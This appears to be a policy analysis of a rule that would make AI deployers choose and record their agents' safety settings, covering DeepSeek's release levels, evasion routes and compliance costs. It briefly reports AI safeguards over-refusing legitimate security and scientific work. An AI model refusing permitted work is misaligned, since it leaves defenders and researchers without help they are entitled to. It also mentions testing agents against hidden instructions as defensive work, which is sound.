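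Many users of open-weight models have a provider. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, its licence let cloud companies offer the model without DeepSeek's involvement, as Inc. Russia notes. A rule that binds whichever company hosts the model for them would cover these users. It would miss only deployers that run the model on their own machines. That takes equipment and engineers, so a business probably wouldn't do it just to avoid a form, but one that already wants to keep customers' data in-house would avoid the rule without intending to.

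A regulator could look for claims agents with no matching supplier account. It could also require the deployer, here the insurer, to complete its record before using the model, wherever the model runs. But as in New York, the rule would prohibit use without a record and nothing would block it. Attestation and a bank's hold on large payments would block only some of that use.

Criminals wouldn't file a record under any rule. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. For such users, the only choice that matters is the one the developer makes before release.

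### DeepSeek's conditions for release

DeepSeek set out how it would make that choice in December 2026, in a document whose Chinese title means "Summary of DeepSeek's AI Systemic Risk Management Policy". IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report on a Chinese technology site, describes three levels:

| Level | How the model compares | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish them |
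| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world's best | Analysis against DeepSeek's safety limits, strict mitigations, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the world's best | No publication unless DeepSeek can show, and record internally, an adequate margin of safety |

DeepSeek compares models separately in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek also approves downloads separately from access through its website or API. A model could therefore be available online but not for download. Separate approval and testing with the guardrails off both make sense because the online service can add protections that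 a downloaded copy lacks.

The levels depend on how a model compares with others, though. If a rival published a stronger open-weight model next month, a DeepSeek model at L2 could drop to L1 and face fewer checks, even though it would be just as dangerous as before. One defence is that withholding a model achieves little once a better one is free. But if every developer reasoned this way, each release would reduce the checks on the next. The toughest level may also rarely apply, because open-weight models are several months behind the leaders, and a typical release would be at L1 or L2 unless it caught up in one of the four areas.

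DeepSeek also reviews its own models, with an internal ethics committee approving L2 releases, according to Inc. Russia. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reports that the limits rest mainly on expert judgement. Delo.ua's *DeepSeek ограничит доступ к своим самым мощным моделям ИИ из-за риска кибератак* adds that DeepSeek regards the policy as a precaution until settled regulation exists and expects to revise it. The company hasn't said that it will withhold any particular model. Even so, a published policy is an improvement for the industry. Actualno cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies came with published safety tests.

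Other Chinese developers have already restricted their models. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before release. Removing an ability sets a minimum level of safety for everyone downstream, because no setting can switch on something the model can't do, though further training might restore part of it.

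This affects how many deployers a gate could cover, since anyone who wants to use a withheld model has to go through a provider, but it doesn't make the insurer choose a payment limit.

### Moving to another supplier or country

One employer told the Cornell researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had dropped them for jobs in New York City. That is lawful, and some of the law's supporters may have wanted it, but applicants in other places still faced the tools without the audit.

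An insurer could avoid the choice by moving its software abroad, even though it can't easily move its customers. It could send claims to a foreign subsidiary or rent a model from a provider in a country without the rule. The sign would be that its recorded use of AI falls while the number of claims per employee stays high. Lawmakers could respond by basing the duty on where the affected customers live and making the insurer responsible whichever supplier it uses. A state that licenses insurers has some power to enforce this, but it has much less power over a small software company with no local office, and its inspectors may be unable to access logs on a foreign server.

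Agreement between governments would close more of the gap, but current policies differ. The White House's voluntary framework, which reviews certain closed models for cyber risk, reportedly doesn't yet cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and "world-leading" models might also face limits on use abroad. If these restrictions became law, an insurer could lose access to the foreign supplier it had moved to, for reasons unrelated to safety settings.

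### Evasion and good faith

Many people would make empty choices without trying to evade anything. A claims director at a small insurer might open the form late on a Friday, pick the middle option, write "appropriate for our business" and feel she had done her duty. This is formal compliance, which means meeting the letter of a requirement without doing the thinking it was meant to produce. The surgical teams whose records showed more completed checks than the video did may not have been dishonest either.

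The difference matters because the remedies conflict. A company that knows its limit is reckless responds to the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. The threat of the same fine would probably lead the claims director to hire a lawyer to make her answer sound better. She needs a shorter form, her own test results to refer to, and someone to ask for help. A regulator that treats everybody as an evader will keep adding questions, and the longer the form gets, the more people will copy their answers.

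Regulators could visit a random sample of deployers and ask the named person to explain one setting. They would give advice and schedule a second visit if the explanation was poor, and impose a penalty if the person made a false statement. Deliberate evaders who could pass as confused would avoid a penalty the first time, but that seems acceptable if most deployers mean well.

| Route | In good faith | As evasion | What would help tell them apart |
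|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming exemption | The definition is unclear and the deployer asked for advice | Staff "approve" everything so that the agent appears only to assist | Approval times, and whether the deployer sought an opinion |
| Copying a template | The template suits the business | The deployer knows the limit is wrong for it | Whether the copied reasons fit the deployer's own figures |
| Leaving it to an integrator | The client lacks expertise | The client wants someone else to blame | Whether the client ever received the list of settings |
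| Using AI to fill in the form | A person checks and changes the draft | Nobody reads it | Whether the named person can explain the answers |
| Widening the purpose | Staff find new uses one at a time | The deployer planned the wider use from the start | Contracts and project plans from before the launch |
| Loosening settings | Each change answers a real problem | The changes stay just below the reporting threshold | The size and timing of the changes |
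| Running an open-weight model | The deployer wants to keep data in-house | It moved after a supplier refused its settings | Whether it kept a record anyway |
| Moving abroad | The foreign supplier is better or cheaper | The same work moved as the rule took effect | The date of the move and the reasons given to the board |

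## What would it cost, and who would pay?

Choosing and recording the settings for one AI system would probably cost a deployer a few thousand euros a year, judging by estimates for similar duties. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for this requirement. Delays and overly strict settings could easily cost more than the paperwork, which would burden very small firms most.

### Deciding and writing it down

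The most detailed figures come from a study that the European Commission ordered while drafting the AI Act. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) listed the tasks that each proposed duty would create, estimated how many minutes each task would take, and multiplied the total by an hourly wage. Their example was an AI system that costs €170,000 to build.

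The estimate covered five duties: training data, record-keeping, informing users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. Meeting them would take about 343 hours a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra staff, security tests and purchases would bring the total to €29,277, about 17% of the system's cost.

Only part of that covers anything like a configuration record. Record-keeping took 37 hours, which cost €1,190, and a twentieth of a data officer's time added €3,200. Human oversight cost €7,764, mostly for a tenth of a data scientist's time. The insurer would need people watching its claims agent under any sensible arrangement, so the rule shouldn't be charged with the full cost of oversight.

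Companies told Renda and colleagues that €32 an hour was too low. The researchers kept the figure because it was the EU average for the information and communication sector, and the companies that objected worked in richer countries. The total leaves out legal fees, and the study has no estimate for the fundamental rights impact assessment because the EU added that duty to the Act later.

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) still relied on the 2021 figures, and put the documentation and information duties at about €8,000 per high-risk system. It estimated that a much simpler duty, entering a system in an EU database, would cost €100 (2.5 hours at €40 an hour). The cost of a forced choice could fall anywhere between these figures, depending on whether the deployer only fills in values or also has to test them and give reasons.

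Unclear rules would raise the cost. The Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act would cost 34% more if technical standards weren't ready in time. It based this on a survey in which 40% of companies gave no figure, and it seems to have counted those companies as expecting no increase. Without them, the average increase is about 57%. A forced-choice rule would also cost more if it took effect before lawmakers published the list of compulsory settings and some worked examples.

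### The dispute over the total

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the AI Act, used the 2021 study to calculate that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the think tank had applied the 17% to all spending on AI. The study assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk and that many companies already did some of the required work. On those assumptions, compliance would cost between €347 million and €726 million in 2025.

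The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs and tests its products. The think tank put the bill for a small business at up to €400,000. CEPS replied that setting up such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year, and that only a company without one would pay the full amount. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff called it "misleading" to include this cost, because most companies making AI already had such a system. Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act*, point out that the Commission's assessment left out some costs the study had counted.

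CEPS makes the stronger argument about the total cost. But the Commission's assumption is least likely to hold for small companies, and CEPS accepts that the cost matters to them. A forced choice would not require a quality management system, but its cost would also depend on scope. A rule covering every agent could cost many times as much as one covering only agents that can make payments.

### Delay and interruption

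Renda and colleagues acknowledge that companies lose money while they wait to launch, but don't estimate how much. Suppose the claims agent saves the insurer €2,000 per working day. If choosing and testing the settings delays the launch by three weeks, the insurer loses €30,000 in savings. The rule isn't responsible for all of that loss, since a careful insurer would test the agent anyway.

A new model version creates a different problem because the agent is already running, and staff must do its work whenever it is offline. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September, so an insurer could face several fresh choices a year. Making each choice might take only six hours of staff time, or €240 at €40 an hour. But if the agent handles 1,000 claims a day and a person needs ten minutes for each, each day offline would take 167 hours of staff time, or about €6,700. The insurer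 may no longer employ enough people to handle those claims.

Nearly all of that cost comes from stopping the agent. The supplier could avoid it by keeping the old version available for, say, 30 days while the insurer decides. If the old version had a serious security flaw, the rule could instead let the new version run with the old settings for two weeks, perhaps with a lower payment limit.

Backup models need settings too. Anthropic once suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An insurer that tried to switch to another model would have had to choose settings for it while claims piled up, so it should choose and test a backup's settings in advance. It should do the same for Opus 4.8, which takes over when Fable's classifiers detect a sensitive request, because testing Fable alone wouldn't show how Opus handles a claim.

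Keeping records current also takes time. ITIF's *How Much Will Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) notes that the AI Act requires companies to update their documents and assessments after substantial changes. In *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) quote someone at Jungheinrich, a German forklift maker, who expected to maintain 20 or 50 documents and didn't know "how to handle this monster, especially when changes occur". The researchers held only 15 interviews, with support from an industry association, so their study can't show how common this worry is.

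### Settings that are too strict

Some deployers will choose stricter settings than their work needs, because a lax setting could lead to a lawsuit, while a director who signs for a strict one will rarely be blamed for slow claims. The available evidence is about caution by suppliers, which have a similar reason to avoid blame.

Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of those are false alarms. A company with 20,000 sessions a month might have up to 1,000 that involve the older model, and couldn't tell from the average how many of them should have stayed with Fable. The rate also varies widely between customers, such as biology laboratories and travel insurers.

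Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Some legitimate scientific or security work could therefore go to the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anthropic expected this to happen less often as testing continued.

Security workers seem to have had a harder time. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August 2026 that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. The article gives no refusal rate for their everyday work, though in OpenAI's own test the general model completed hardly any advanced security requests. Such refusals can make people less safe, because a defender who can't reproduce an attack may be unable to check that a repair works.

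The insurer's strict filter for personal information held back 40 of 500 test letters. If the insurer sends 1,000 letters a day, staff would have to check 80. At three minutes each, that takes four hours a day and costs €40,000 over 250 working days. But an insurer that never changed a strict default would pay the same amount. Forced choice costs more only if having to sign for a setting leads people to choose a stricter one than the default would have been.

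### Checking the records

Outside reviewers charge far more per hour than the staff who write the records. Renda and colleagues used rates of €400 an hour for document review and €300 an hour for an on-site audit. Checking compliance with the record-keeping duty took four hours of each and cost €2,800, more than twice the €1,190 of staff time spent keeping the records.

Public inspectors would be cheaper. The Commission assumes that a national official costs about €60,000 a year and works 2,000 hours. Suppose a country has 100,000 deployments under the rule, and an inspector needs four hours to read a record and ask a few questions. Checking a random 2% each year would take four inspectors and cost €240,000, or €2.40 per deployment. Checking all of them would take 200 inspectors and cost €12 million, or €120 per deployment.

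Four hours would not be enough to test a system. The Commission planned on 50 extra staff for its AI Office to supervise at least 230 AI systems, up to 100 more systems within online platforms, and hundreds of smaller ones. If inspectors checked 2% of deployers a year, each would be checked only once in 50 years on average, so inspectors would have to visit riskier deployers more often.

### The insurer and a three-person firm

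The illustration below compares an insurer that has 500 staff and ten agents with a three-person firm that handles travel claims and has one agent. The hours are invented. The wage is the Commission's €40 an hour, and the audit fee comes from the 2021 study.

| First-year cost | Insurer | Three-person firm |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rule and setting up a procedure | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Choosing, testing and recording settings (32 hours per agent) | 320 hours | 32 hours |
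| Three fresh choices (6 hours each per agent) | 180 hours | 18 hours |
| Total staff time | 540 hours | 90 hours |
| Staff cost at €40 an hour | €21,600 | €3,600 |
| One-day outside audit at €300 an hour | €2,400 | €2,400 |
| Total | €24,000 | €6,000 |
| Cost per agent | €2,400 | €6,000 |
| Cost per employee | €48 | €2,000 |

The small firm pays a quarter as much as the insurer in total, but about 42 times as much per employee. By the earlier inequality, if one deployer in ten chooses wrongly, the rule is worth its cost to the small firm only when a wrong setting would cost more than about €43,000. The figure for each of the insurer's agents is about €17,000. The small firm would also be more likely to pay an outside lawyer, a cost the table leaves out.

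Heavier duties would make the gap much worse. Renda and colleagues estimate the first-year cost of a quality management system and one approved product with this formula, which they use for companies of up to 100 people:

Total cost = fixed cost + variable cost × (number of staff ÷ 100)

A company with 100 employees and no existing management system would pay €264,400 to €401,450, or roughly €2,600 to €4,000 per employee. For a company of three, the formula gives about €170,000 to €241,000, or €57,000 to €80,000 per employee. Lawmakers should therefore be very wary of adding a general management system requirement to a rule about choosing settings.

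Customers would probably bear some of these costs. Renda and colleagues assume that developers pass their costs down to deployers and end users. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises their study for stopping at the total compliance cost, without examining the burden on small firms or what consumers would pay. The criticism is right about consumers but a little unfair about small firms, which have their own chapter in the study. If the insurer passed on its whole €24,000 to 100,000 policyholders, each would pay 24 cents, while a three-person firm with 200 clients would have to charge each of them €30 to recover its costs.

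### Would large companies gain?

Companies interviewed by Hacker and colleagues expected large customers to cope because they have compliance departments. Smaller customers might decide not to use AI at all. In the illustration, the cost is probably too low to drive many firms away by itself, but a firm already unsure might give up on AI.

The rule could further entrench large suppliers. Suppose building and running an access gate costs €500,000 a year. A cloud company with 10,000 business customers would spend €50 per customer, while a new rival with 100 would spend €5,000. Changing supplier would also require new tests and records. For the insurer's ten agents, that would take 320 hours and cost €12,800, which gives the insurer a reason to stay with its existing supplier. A common format for configuration records would reduce this cost, though the insurer would still have to test the new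 model.

Special access already favours some large companies. Axios reports that OpenAI is letting companies such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build its less restricted security models into their own products and services. But that advantage comes from OpenAI's vetting. A forced choice would give access to anyone who made it, so a small company might prefer it to an approval process.

Loosening rules can also help large companies. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* argues that the EU's plans to relax its digital rules could entrench large foreign technology companies, and calls the estimated savings "overly simplistic and one-sided". The claim that a forced choice would entrench large providers is plausible but unproven. That claim would be much stronger if every supplier had to build its own gate and nobody offered a shared one.

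### Work that the customer can't do well

Critics could also say that the rule moves work from developers, who know the model, to customers, who don't. They would be right about some settings. If 10,000 customers each spent 20 hours testing the same model against hidden instructions, the total cost would be €8 million at €40 an hour. The developer could run a much better test in 1,000 hours for €40,000. A lazy developer might prefer the rule, because the developer could ask customers to choose a filter instead of making the model harder to trick.

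But the developer can't do all of the work either. The person from Jungheinrich called this "a chicken-and-egg problem" because the supplier doesn't know what the customer will use the system for, so it can't tell the customer everything the customer needs to know.

Renda and colleagues deliberately treated developers and deployers as one group in their 2021 study, so it can't show how much work would shift from developers to deployers. A rule could limit that shift by requiring deployers to choose only the settings that depend on their own business.

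### Thresholds

A threshold would spare many small deployers. Basing it on the agent's access makes more sense than basing it on the model's capability. For example, the rule might apply only to agents that can pay out more than €5,000 a day or read more than 1,000 customers' records. Under a capability threshold, the three-person firm could escape the rule by using a modest model, even though its agent could still pay claims.

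Deployers below the threshold would then have no reason to think about their settings, and those near it would mostly think about how to stay below it. That does some good, because a firm that caps its agent at €4,900 a day has limited its losses. But the firm may never consider whether a €500 cap would have been enough.

Lawmakers could also vary the duties by company size. In 2025 the European Commission proposed extending small firms' lighter documentation duties to slightly larger companies, and expected this to save each of those companies about €2,000 per high-risk system. But size is a poor guide to harm, because a company of three people can run an agent that holds 50,000 customers' addresses.

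### Standard profiles and supplied tests

With a standard profile, the three-person firm would pick a ready-made group of settings for small travel claims. Suppose it spent 8 hours learning the rule, 6 on the initial choice and 2 on each of three later choices. That comes to 20 hours, or €800. If public inspectors checked a sample of records so that firms didn't have to pay for audits, the firm's first-year cost would fall from €6,000 to €800.

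Using a profile saves staff time mostly by removing work that might have changed the firm's mind. The firm would no longer test several limits on its own old claims, and its reasons would come from whoever wrote the profile. One compromise is to leave the payment limit and the daily limit blank in every profile. The firm would still have to think about the two numbers that depend most on its business, and could leave the filters to the supplier.

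Tests by the supplier would save time without fixing the settings. A large supplier could try 10,000 emails with hidden instructions, while a small firm might manage 100. But the firm would get the results in a document it could easily file unread, and the supplier would be assessing its own product. The supplier's sample claims might also look nothing like the firm's.

It would be better for the supplier to provide the test software and let the firm run it on its own claims. The firm would need perhaps half a day, and someone there would have to look at the claims the agent got wrong.
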